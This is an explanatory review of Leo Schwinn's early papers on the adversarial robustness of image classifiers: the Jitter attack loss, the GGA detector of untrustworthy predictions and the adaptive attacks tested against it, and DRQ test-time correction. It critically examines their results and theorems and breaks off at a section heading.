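# Leo Schwinn's early work on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

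## How image classifiers are attacked, and the Jitter loss for stronger attacks

Leo Schwinn, a lecturer at the Technical University of Munich, studies the weaknesses of large language models and began with those of image classifiers. According to the staff page *Dr. Leo Schwinn* at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), Schwinn did doctoral work there from 2019 to 2022 and had a research stay at the Mila institute in Quebec in 2022. Schwinn then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Erlangen and as an engineer at Robert Bosch, on computer vision for autonomous driving, before moving to Munich in November 2023. The title of Schwinn's 2023 dissertation, *Detektion, Quantifikation und Mitigation von Robustheitsanfälligkeiten in Tiefen Neuronalen Netzen* (detection, quantification and mitigation of robustness failures in deep neural networks), describes the papers of the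 Erlangen years fairly well.

An image classifier turns pixel values into one raw score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the same thing. The attacker has a perturbation budget, written ε. In the most common setting no pixel value may move by more than 8/255 of its full range (a limit in the ℓ∞ norm). Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, one with full access to the model and its gradients, and the standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

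$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^{t} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here f(x) are the logits, y is the correct class, and L is the loss, which rises as the classifier gets more wrong. Each step moves every pixel by η in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then returns the image to the set S of allowed images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. It is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. Some defences hide useful gradients, by design or through a numerical accident, so PGD makes little progress and the model looks robust. This is called gradient obfuscation. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020)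 tested published defences with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks. One of the four alone lowered accuracy below the published figure in 45 of 49 cases. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one defence's accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%.

Defences have improved slowly since then. On the CIFAR10 leaderboard of RobustBench, which tests defences with AutoAttack, a well-known 2018 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best entry as of April 2026 has 73.71%. The best entry used adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples, with 300 million synthetic images added. Another model scored 75.28% until an adaptive attack, designed for that particular defence, reduced its score to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On unattacked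 images, their accuracy is on average 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The highest achievable robust accuracy may be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that results in scaling studies level off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

### From better gradients to a better loss

When gains are in single digits, the quality of the attack matters as much as the quality of the defence. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, first worked on the gradient in the PGD formula, which describes the surface at a single point, though that surface may be spiky. Their attack takes the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the image and follows a weighted average of all the gradients so far, with less weight on distant points.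 It needed 74% of PGD's running time to match PGD's results. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR10 model only from 48.4% to 47.0%, but it lowered accuracy from 27.1% to zero against a defence with obfuscated gradients, which one existing attack also achieved.

The next attack paper kept the gradient rule and changed the loss. Schwinn, René Raab, An Nguyen, Dario Zanca and Björn Eskofier, Schwinn's doctoral supervisor, posted *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* in May 2021 and published an expanded version in *Applied Intelligence* in 2023. They collected 19 published CIFAR10 classifiers, all trained to resist attack, and examined which images the models misclassified and which wrong classes they chose.

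To answer that question, they attacked 17 of the models with Auto-PGD, the AutoAttack version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All 17 models withstood the attack on 3,319 of the 10,000 test images, and all 17 failed on 2,471. In the journal version, which used 19 models, the counts are 3,298 and 2,423. Since every model fails on the same quarter or so of the test set, picking the best model for each image would not help there. Some of these failures arguably come from the dataset. Among the images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, Schwinn and colleagues (2023) show a seaplane that is classified as a ship under attack, and a golf cart and an ambulance, both labelled as cars, that are classified as trucks.

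The classifiers tended to make the same few errors. They mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, cars for trucks, planes for ships (the authors suggest this is because the backgrounds are similar), and deer for frogs or birds. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, could produce any of nine wrong classes, but it kept producing one or two. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, only 17% of the possible confusions occurred.

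Two further observations shaped the Jitter loss. First, the attack loss climbed steadily from the first step on images that no model could defend, but hardly moved on images that every model defended, as if the attack had started on a plateau. Second, four models were much harder to assess than the rest, with a gap of more than seven points between ordinary PGD and stronger attacks. Two of the four were unusually confident, and the other two had logits so close to zero that their top class never reached a probability of 0.51. Earlier work had already tied very large logits to failed attacks, but the problem with very small ones was new.

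### How the loss works

Three losses were in common use. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss omits the softmax and subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest logit among the wrong classes. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), from Croce and Hein, divides this difference by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change the loss.

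Jitter gets the same invariance in a different way. It divides the logits z by their largest absolute value, multiplies them by a constant α, which the authors set to 10, and only then applies the softmax:

$$\hat{s} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\alpha \cdot \frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}\right)$$

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 10,000 does not change its decision on any image. For example, if an image belongs to the first of three classes, a classifier with logits of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 labels it correctly, and so does one with logits of 200, 100 and −100.

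| Logits | Plain softmax | Logits after scaling | Softmax after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 | 0.338, 0.334, 0.328 | 10, 5, −5 | 0.9933, 0.0067, 0.0000003 |
| 200, 100, −100 | 1, 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 10, 5, −5 | 0.9933, 0.0067, 0.0000003 |

In the second row the plain softmax is saturated. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the cross-entropy to exactly zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to step in. In the first row the plain softmax is almost flat, so the loss hardly changes from one step to the next. The cross-entropy gradient also weights each wrong class by its probability, so the attack pushes towards the second and third classes about equally, although the second is three times closer to becoming the predicted class. Scaling removes both problems, and the attack then works the same way on both classifiers.

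Jitter also replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between ŝ and the true label, written as a vector Y with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. This change alone improves the attack only slightly. Its purpose is to make the loss depend on every class output. Cross-entropy depends only on the output for the correct class, so noise on the other outputs would not affect it.

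The third component is noise, which gives the method its name. After each pass through the network, the attack adds Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to the scaled softmax output. In the example above, ŝ differs from the true label by less than 0.01 in every entry, while a typical σ is 0.1. The noise therefore largely determines the direction of a single step, and some steps lead away from the goal. But it also lets the attack explore, whereas an attack that always takes the steepest way up cannot leave a plateau or try a class that looks unpromising at the start.

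Last, once the predicted class ŷ is wrong, Jitter divides the loss by the size of the perturbation γ, so that raising the loss further also means shrinking the change to the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Jitter}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\|\hat{s} + n - Y\|_2}{\|\gamma\|_p} & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq y \\[2ex] \|\hat{s} + n - Y\|_2 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \end{cases}$$

The attack overwrites a successful image only with a smaller change that also succeeds, so this part cannot cost it any successes.

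### What the tests found

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* compared all the losses using the same attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. Jitter beat the next-best loss on all 19 models. The most striking case is a defence by Jin and Rinard, one of the two with tiny logits. Its accuracy was 52.33% under attack with cross-entropy, 21.33% with DLR and 7.54% with Jitter. Most of Jitter's leads were small, with a median of about half a percentage point and 15 of the 19 below one point.

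The authors took the loss apart on the Jin and Rinard model. Scaling alone accounts for 34.05 points of the drop, the Euclidean distance for 0.16 and the noise for 10.59. It would be easy to read this as a triumph of scaling, but DLR was already insensitive to scale and had already won most of those points. What Jitter adds to DLR is the noise. The authors' own control makes this plain: DLR with noise reaches 7.61% on the same model, practically level with Jitter. (It is also a single model, and one picked out by the very defect that scaling repairs.)

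Schwinn and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 30 models, including seven on CIFAR100 and two on ImageNet, and added two other attacks, B&B and FMN. Jitter performed best on 29 of the models. On the other model, nearly every attack reduced accuracy to about zero. On average, Jitter reached a given success rate 35% faster than DLR and 49% faster than cross-entropy.

In an appendix, Schwinn and his coauthors also added noise to the CW and DLR losses. Jitter was then the strongest attack on only 11 of the 21 CIFAR10 models, though it lost by at most about 0.6 points on the others. It still won all seven comparisons on CIFAR100. DLR did slightly worse with noise on three CIFAR10 models, although the paper states that noise never hurt the older losses. Still, adding noise to the output seems to strengthen gradient attacks in general, and to matter more than the choice of loss.

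It is less clear why noise makes the attack stronger. Schwinn and colleagues' explanation is that noise spreads the attack over more target classes. Jitter did produce 36% more distinct confusions than cross-entropy and 155% more than DLR, and adding noise to CW and DLR raised their diversity by about half. But diversity and success rose together, and no experiment varied one while holding the other fixed. Noise might instead help the attack escape plateaus, with the variety of wrong answers as a by-product. Schwinn and colleagues also mention a related explanation, from theoretical work on how noisy gradient descent escapes poor local optima, and leave the question open.

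The journal version also tested a larger budget of 1,000 model evaluations, split into five restarts of 200 steps. The table compares some of those results with the AutoAttack results for the same defences on RobustBench. Entries are robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defence | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | DLR, 100 steps | Jitter, 100 steps | DLR, 1,000 evaluations | Jitter, 1,000 evaluations | AutoAttack |
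|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | 52.34 | 21.33 | 7.54 | 12.43 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.14 | 51.29 | 47.85 | 50.19 | 43.62 | 41.44 |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.83 | 47.05 | 44.49 | 46.69 | 43.45 | 43.21 |
| Pang and colleagues | 61.62 | 56.28 | 54.48 | 55.97 | 54.10 | 53.74 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 60.88 | 60.08 | 60.62 | 59.90 | 59.53 |

On every CIFAR10 model, 100 steps of Jitter lowered accuracy more than 1,000 evaluations of DLR, which supports the method better than the half-point median does. With the larger budget, Jitter comes within half a point of AutoAttack on three of these five defences and beats it on one. The short run still overestimates robustness, giving 7.54% for a model whose robustness is nearer 1% and missing by more than six points on the Ding model.

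### Was the comparison fair?

Jitter had an advantage in the main test because the authors tuned σ separately for each model, choosing from five values between 0 and 0.2 on a batch of 100 images, while the rival losses were not tuned. This is legitimate for finding a model's worst case and adds only about 1% to the running time, but it makes the comparison between losses slightly unfair. The tuning probably explains little of the result. Jitter's typical lead is half a percentage point, and one image in a batch of 100 is a full point, so the tuning could hardly have detected differences that small. The authors also found similar success rates for all values from 0.05 to 0.2. A bigger concern with leads this small is that the journal's results table gives one number per model and attack, with no spread over repeated runs, although the method is random.

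The comparison of perturbation sizes deserves more suspicion. Jitter's changes to the image had an average ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) of 0.19, against 0.52 to 0.55 for the other three losses, but those losses made no attempt to keep the change small. Schwinn and colleagues (2023) later applied the same shrinking procedure to cross-entropy and CW. This made their perturbations smaller, but Jitter's were still the smallest on average, which the authors attribute to Jitter succeeding earlier and so having more steps left for shrinking. They give no figures for this test. Their headline claim that Jitter's norm is 4.20 times smaller comes from an average that also includes B&B and FMN, whose perturbations were more than twice as large as those of the three losses. Compared with the three losses alone, Jitter's norm is a little under three times smaller.

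### Later use

Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes Jitter, but its version differs from the one used in the paper's experiments. It fixes the noise at 0.1 for every model and by default runs 10 steps of plain PGD instead of 100 steps of Auto-PGD. It also returns the image from the last step, even if only an earlier image fooled the model. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix lacks a safeguard against this too. With its default settings, the library version is therefore likely to be weaker than the attack reported in the paper.

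Later papers mostly use Jitter as one of several tests. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) and *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) apply it to classifiers trained on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic replacements for a full training set. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) runs five iterations of it per image against compressed networks. AutoAttack remains the standard. Where RobustBench's CIFAR10 leaderboard lists a robust accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the lower figure comes from adaptive attacks, attacks that try each wrong class in turn, or adversarial images transferred from a related model, not from Jitter.

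## Detecting untrustworthy predictions by comparing gradients

Even the best model on the CIFAR10 leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. An easier option than building a more robust classifier is to leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs for a person to check. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) presented such a detector, geometric gradient analysis (GGA), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). GGA is designed to detect both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits will assign some digit to a picture of a shoe, possibly with high confidence.

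### How the detector works

PGD follows the gradient of the loss for one class, the correct one. GGA computes a gradient for every class in turn, as if each were the correct label, and keeps only the sign at each pixel. The authors call the result a saliency map:

$$s_i(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), i)\right)$$

An entry of +1 means that a brighter pixel would raise the loss for class i, and −1 means that it would lower it. The authors found that signs worked better than the full gradients. GGA then takes the cosine similarity of every two maps:

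$$c_{ij} = \frac{s_i \cdot s_j}{\|s_i\|\,\|s_j\|}$$

For vectors of signs, this is simply the share of pixels on which two maps agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose a four-pixel image, which the network takes for a cat, has these maps:

- cat: (−1, +1, −1, −1)
- dog: (+1, −1, +1, +1)
- truck: (+1, −1, −1, +1)

The dot product of the dog and truck vectors is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and each vector has length 2, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The cat and dog vectors have opposite signs in every entry, so their similarity is −1. The similarity of cat and truck is −0.5.

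Ten classes make 45 pairs, of which nine include the predicted class and 36 do not. GGA summarises each group by its mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and energy (usually the sum of squares), which gives ten numbers per image. These go to LODA, a standard anomaly detector that projects them onto 100 random directions and keeps a histogram for each. LODA gives a high anomaly score to inputs that fall where the histograms are nearly empty. The authors fitted LODA only on training images that the network classified correctly, so the detector needs no examples of attacks, and the classifier needs no retraining.

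The detector's main computation is one gradient per class. On CIFAR100, the authors reduced this computation by using only the five classes with the highest scores. The AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random clean image as more trustworthy than a random bad one, fell only from 98.0% to 97.7%.

### Why the gradients should align

When the network correctly recognises a handwritten 7, the maps for the other nine digits are mostly similar, and the map for 7 points the opposite way. On attacked and out-of-distribution images, the maps for the non-predicted classes are less similar.

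Part of this pattern is plain algebra. If the loss is cross-entropy, z are the logits, p the probabilities and ŷ the predicted class, then for any other class i

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), i) = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_i \approx \nabla_x z_{\hat{y}} - \nabla_x z_i$$

where the approximation holds if the network is confident. All the non-predicted classes share the first term, because whatever makes the image look less like a 7 lowers the loss for every other digit. The gradients of all ten classes, weighted by their probabilities, also add up to zero, so the gradient for 7 has to oppose the weighted sum of the others.

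But the same algebra applies to a confident wrong prediction, which is what PGD produces, so it can't explain why the maps differ for attacked images. To explain this, Schwinn and colleagues draw on work by Jetley, Lord and Torr, who associated each class with particular directions in image space along which the network's output curves strongly. Schwinn's group argues that images like the training data lie on these directions and have gradients that point along or against them, while attacked and OOD images lie elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and GGA rests on the observation that the maps differ.

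### The theorem on local minima

The preprint had a different explanation, and a theorem to go with it. There, Schwinn and colleagues argued that a correctly classified image sits at a local minimum of the loss for its predicted class, so that the gradients of the other classes all point away from that minimum. To identify such minima, they defined a quantity ζ for points x̃ near the image x:

$$\zeta_x(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\langle -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}),\; x - \tilde{x} \rangle}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x})\|\,\|x - \tilde{x}\|}$$

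ζ is the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction at x̃ and the direction from x̃ back to x. If x is at the bottom of a round bowl, ζ is 1 at every other point. By the theorem, x is a local minimum if and only if the lower limit of ζ, as x̃ approaches x, is at least zero.

One half of the theorem is false. Take f(x) = x⁴(2 + sin(1/x)) with f(0) = 0. The bracket is never below 1, so f has a strict minimum at zero. Its derivative is

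$$f'(x) = 4x^3\left(2 + \sin\tfrac{1}{x}\right) - x^2\cos\tfrac{1}{x}$$

and close to zero the second term outweighs the first and keeps changing sign. At x = 1/(2πn), for every whole number n from 2 upwards, the derivative equals 8x³ − x², which is negative. The function is falling there as x moves away from its own minimum, so ζ is −1, and such points lie arbitrarily close to zero. The function also meets the smoothness condition of the lemma that is supposed to prove this half. (With x⁶ in place of x⁴ it is even twice continuously differentiable, and the theorem still fails.) The proof goes wrong when it divides by the length of the gradient. That length shrinks to zero at a minimum, so an error term that was negligible before the division may not be negligible after it.

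The other half is true, but the printed proof does not establish it. The proof shows that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive semi-definite at x, and concludes that x is a minimum. This does not follow. The second derivative of x³ at zero is zero, which counts as positive semi-definite, yet zero is not a minimum. A different argument does prove it. On each small sphere around x, the gradient at the point of lowest loss has no component along the sphere, so the direction of steepest descent is either straight towards x or straight away from it. The condition on ζ rules out the second case. The lowest loss on the sphere therefore cannot fall as the sphere grows, so x is a minimum.

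The UAI version keeps the theorem, with the same proof in an appendix, but relies on it much less. Schwinn and colleagues dropped it from the abstract and replaced the explanation based on local minima with the one based on class-specific directions. They now use the theorem only to introduce a preliminary experiment on whether the gradient of the predicted class alone is enough to detect untrustworthy predictions. They estimated ζ from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. This estimate separated right from wrong predictions to some degree on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR10, and an attacker could get around it by moving the image towards a local minimum. They therefore compared the gradients of all classes. GGA does not compute ζ, so its detection rates do not depend on the theorem.

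### Detection rates

Schwinn and colleagues compared GGA with three older detectors. The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel flags an image when its highest class probability is low. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and changes the image slightly, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues fits a Gaussian distribution to the network's internal features for each class and measures how far a new input lies from these distributions. Unlike GGA, the Mahalanobis method needs adversarial examples for training.

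The table shows the percentage of bad inputs each method caught on CIFAR10, with the threshold set so that 95% of clean images pass. B&B is an attack that stops at the border between two classes.

| Input | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | GGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise within the budget | 10.5 | 25.3 | 93.1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Rotation by up to 45 degrees | 55.1 | 45.1 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
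| B&B, ℓ∞ budget | 97.5 | 14.0 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| B&B, ℓ2 budget | 95.4 | 14.5 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| OOD images | 77.2 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 84.2 |

The zeros for PGD are expected because PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier has already failed. The wrong answer ends up with a probability near one, so a detector that looks for low confidence does not flag the image. B&B leaves the image on the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and the simple baseline beats GGA there. The authors kept the softmax score out of GGA's features to make the comparison cleaner, but they suggest adding it in practice, which would probably close that gap.

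GGA also performs worse than the Mahalanobis method on OOD images, scoring 84.2% against 88.2% on CIFAR10 and 83.5% against 86.2% on CIFAR100, although the authors point out that the Mahalanobis method was tuned using OOD data. GGA's clearest advantages are on adversarial examples. It detected 98.9% of PGD examples on MNIST, against 12.4% for Mahalanobis, and 98.1% of ℓ∞ B&B examples on CIFAR100, against 52.1%.

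The OOD test for the two CIFAR datasets was fairly easy, since it used photographed house numbers and two kinds of pure random noise. Animals or vehicles that the network had not learned would be harder to tell from the training data. In a test on fetal heart recordings, GGA caught 96.7% of PGD attacks but only about 76% of B&B attacks. ODIN's AUROC on those recordings was 0.0, meaning it ranked nearly every bad input above nearly every clean one. Reversing its score would have made it almost perfect, so we can learn little about ODIN from that comparison.

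At a threshold that passes 95% of clean images, GGA wrongly flags the other 5%. If one image in a thousand were an attack, it would raise more than fifty false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Attacks designed to evade the detector

The PGD attack in that table was not designed to evade the detector, which a white-box attacker would know about. Schwinn and colleagues therefore designed adaptive attacks. The simpler ones are targeted attacks that push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, in the hope that the maps of the remaining classes will align as they do on a clean image. The more elaborate one, the cosine similarity attack, is designed to align the maps directly. It weights the average similarity of the non-predicted classes' maps by 0.8 and the ordinary cross-entropy loss by 0.2.

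On CIFAR10, GGA detected 90.3% of the examples from the targeted attack with cross-entropy, but only 69.7% of those from the cosine similarity attack. An attacker needs to get past both the classifier and the detector, and the cosine similarity attack did so on fewer images, because it fooled the classifier on only 1,354 of 10,000, whereas the targeted attack fooled it on all of them. The authors do not give the number of images that got past both, so the table shows rounded results calculated by multiplying their figures.

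| Dataset | Targeted: fool the classifier | Targeted: detected | Targeted: pass both | Cosine: fool the classifier | Cosine: detected | Cosine: pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 95.4% | 460 | 561 | 72.1% | 160 |
| CIFAR10 | 10,000 | 90.3% | 970 | 1,354 | 69.7% | 410 |
| CIFAR100 | 10,000 | 96.9% | 310 | 857 | 71.6% | 240 |

So the plain targeted attack is the stronger test on all three datasets, and on CIFAR10 it gets more than twice as many images past GGA as the cosine similarity attack. A good adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than a plain one. With the weight on its similarity term set to zero, the cosine similarity attack would be ordinary PGD, which fools the classifier every time and gets about 740 CIFAR10 images past GGA. Since the cosine similarity attack uses more information and still does worse, it is badly balanced or badly optimised.

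The authors draw a more favourable conclusion, that an attack cannot easily fake the geometry of the gradients while also causing an error. They may be right, but a weak attack would produce the same numbers, and there are reasons to suspect that this one was weak. The saliency maps are gradients, so the attack has to differentiate the network twice, and for this the authors replaced its ReLU activation functions with smoother ones. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so it gives the attack no gradient, and the authors do not explain what they used in its place. The attack also targets only one of the ten statistics rather than LODA's final score.

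To check for gradient obfuscation, the authors plotted the average similarity around a single MNIST image, in two directions, and found a smooth surface. They think this suggests that an attack could use the average as its objective. If so, the low success of their own attack on this objective is even more puzzling. They acknowledge that the attack may suffer from obfuscated gradients and invite other researchers to find a better attack.

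A determined attacker would also try every wrong class, not just one chosen at random. CIFAR10 has nine wrong classes per image, and if each had an independent 9.7% chance of passing both hurdles, about 60% of the images would get through. The chances are surely not independent, and the true figure is probably lower, but the published detection rate does not account for attackers who try several targets.

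### The record of such detectors

In 2017, four years before GGA, Carlini and Wagner broke ten published detectors of adversarial examples. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a position paper on language models, to support their judgement that early detectors of small image perturbations "proved largely ineffective". They do not mention GGA, and a 2017 result cannot show that a 2021 method fails. But GGA belongs to the family of detectors they describe, and Schwinn co-wrote both the GGA paper and the position paper.

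The only failures shown for GGA are on the tenth or so of CIFAR10 images where its authors' own targeted attack succeeds. This is weak evidence in its favour, because nobody else seems to have published an attack on it. The same position paper counts more than 50 defences from leading venues that adaptive attacks broke, and it would be surprising if GGA's detection rates survived a serious attempt.

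Later work on detection has mostly overlooked GGA, even when the ideas are similar. Lust and Condurache (2023), in *GIT*, use gradients with respect to the network's weights to detect several kinds of error, and compare their method with Mahalanobis and two other gradient-based detectors. Their results still support one of GGA's advantages, that it needs no attack examples for training. When they trained the Mahalanobis detector on one simple attack and tested it on another, DeepFool, its AUROC on CIFAR10 was 45.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

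The method most similar to GGA is probably GradTrust, which Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) introduced in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*. It also uses gradients for classes that the network did not predict, but only in the last layer and only for the ten likeliest classes. They tested it on ordinary mistakes, which GGA's main results leave out, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 14 networks. They compared it with ODIN and other methods, but not with GGA. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) instead look for unusual jumps between a network's layers, and their overview of earlier detectors also omits GGA. *GradID* (2025) uses the geometry of gradients, estimating how many dimensions they effectively occupy, and reports detection rates above 92% on CIFAR10 against attacks that include AutoAttack.

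## Correcting predictions at test time with decision region quantification

GGA can flag a doubtful prediction but cannot correct it. One year later, *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) introduced decision region quantification (DRQ), which tries to correct such predictions. Like GGA, DRQ leaves the trained classifier unchanged. It needs no training data and works on a single test image.

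Decision region quantification was designed as a single method for two kinds of distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and test data. Natural shifts include noise, blur and rotation, while adversarial examples are the worst case. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately. Training on heavily altered images helps against noise and blur but does little against attacks, and roughly the opposite is true of adversarial training. Some existing test-time methods need a whole batch of test images, and others adjust the network's weights for each image. Purification methods, which clean an image before classification, usually need a second trained network.

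### How the method works

The decision region of a class is the set of all possible images that the classifier assigns to that class. It may consist of several separate pieces. The local decision region of an image is the piece that contains it, meaning all the images one can reach from it by gradual changes without changing the predicted label.

Decision region quantification (DRQ) assumes that correct predictions withstand small changes to the image better than wrong ones. For example, noise or an attack may have pushed an image of a dog into a small region classified as "cat" inside a large region classified as "dog". The classifier's prediction depends only on the point where the image lies, whereas DRQ compares the regions around that point in three steps.

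Calibration sets how far to look. DRQ searches for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a different class with a confidence of at least c, and takes the distance to it as the search radius ε:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\tilde{x}} \left\{ \|x - \tilde{x}\|_p : F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x),\; f(\tilde{x}) \geq c \right\}$$

Here F is the predicted class and f is the probability the classifier gives it. For models without adversarial training, Schwinn and his co-authors set c to the classifier's confidence in the original image. For adversarially trained models, they skipped this step and used twice the training budget, or 16/255 for the CIFAR models trained in the ℓ∞ norm.

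For each class i, exploration then finds the image x̃ᵢ within the radius ε that the classifier most confidently assigns to that class. Classes with no such image are excluded.

In the quantification step, an attack starts from each x̃ᵢ and lowers the probability fᵢ of class i as far as it can within a smaller radius αε, where α is a fraction that the authors set to 0.5. DRQ chooses the class whose probability remains highest:

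$$F_{\text{DRQ}}(x) = \arg\max_{i}\; \min_{\hat{x} \in B(\tilde{x}_i;\, \alpha\varepsilon)} f_i(\hat{x})$$

B is the ball of all images within the given distance of x̃ᵢ.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier labels a single-pixel image as a cat with a probability of 0.70. The table gives both probabilities as the pixel becomes darker or brighter.

| Change in brightness | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 |
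|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dog | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With c = 0.70, the nearest dog prediction that reaches this confidence is at +4, so ε is 4. Within that radius, the most confident cat prediction is at 0, the unchanged image, and the most confident dog prediction is at +4. Both have a confidence of 0.70, so confidence alone cannot decide between them. The attack then moves up to two steps from each point to lower the probability of the class predicted there. Both runs end at +2, where the cat probability has fallen to 0.40 and the dog probability to 0.60. Since the dog probability is higher, DRQ changes the label to dog.

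In this example, the image already had the highest confidence for cat, so exploring the predicted class changed nothing. This search matters for attacked images because, as Schwinn and colleagues observed, without it an attacker can mislead the comparison by choosing how far the image lies from the border of another class.

All three steps repurpose ordinary attacks. Calibration uses FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change, and the other two steps use PGD. DRQ uses fixed starting points, so it always gives the same answer for the same image.

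### What it costs

In the paper's tests, accuracy stopped improving at about 20 PGD iterations per step. With ten classes and 20 iterations in each of two steps, DRQ needs about 400 forward and backward passes per image, not counting calibration, while the plain classifier needs one forward pass.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so running DRQ on all of them would take about 40,000 passes per image. For natural shifts, Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran it only on the ten classes with the highest logits. This shortcut is unsafe under attack because an attacker who knows about it can push the correct class out of the top ten. They left out a full adversarial test on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

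### What the theory guarantees

The paper's theoretical part is about how DRQ smooths out spurious predictions when there are two classes. Let u(x) be the probability of dog, so the label is cat whenever u is below 0.5. Suppose that u has its lowest value within a distance of 2ε at the image x, and that u is strongly convex there with a constant μ. At a minimum, this means that u rises at least as fast as a quadratic bowl:

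$$u(y) \geq u(x) + \mu\,\|y - x\|^2$$

The most confident cat is then x itself, and an attack that moves ε/2 away from it raises u by at least με²/4. The most confident dog lies at distance ε, and an attack that moves ε/2 back towards x still ends at least ε/2 away from it. The dog probability after DRQ with α = 0.5 therefore satisfies

$$u_{\text{DRQ}}(x) \geq u(x) + \frac{\mu}{4}\varepsilon^2$$

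Schwinn and colleagues do not discuss the size of this guaranteed rise, but their assumptions tightly limit it. At a distance of 2ε, u must be at least u(x) + 4με². Since a probability cannot exceed 1, με² is at most (1 − u(x))/4, and the guaranteed rise is at most (1 − u(x))/16. For the bound alone to change the label, u(x) + (1 − u(x))/16 must reach 0.5. This requires u(x) ≥ 7/15, or about 0.467, so the theorem can guarantee a correction only where the classifier was already almost undecided.

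In the invented example, u rose from 0.30 to 0.60, but the largest rise the theorem could guarantee from the same starting point was 0.044. The example breaks the assumption of strong convexity because the dog probability climbs quickly and then levels off. Probabilities follow the same pattern when a small pocket of wrong predictions lies inside a large, confident region. The theorem is correct, but it does not cover the corrections for which DRQ seems most useful, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

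### Results on natural and worst-case shifts

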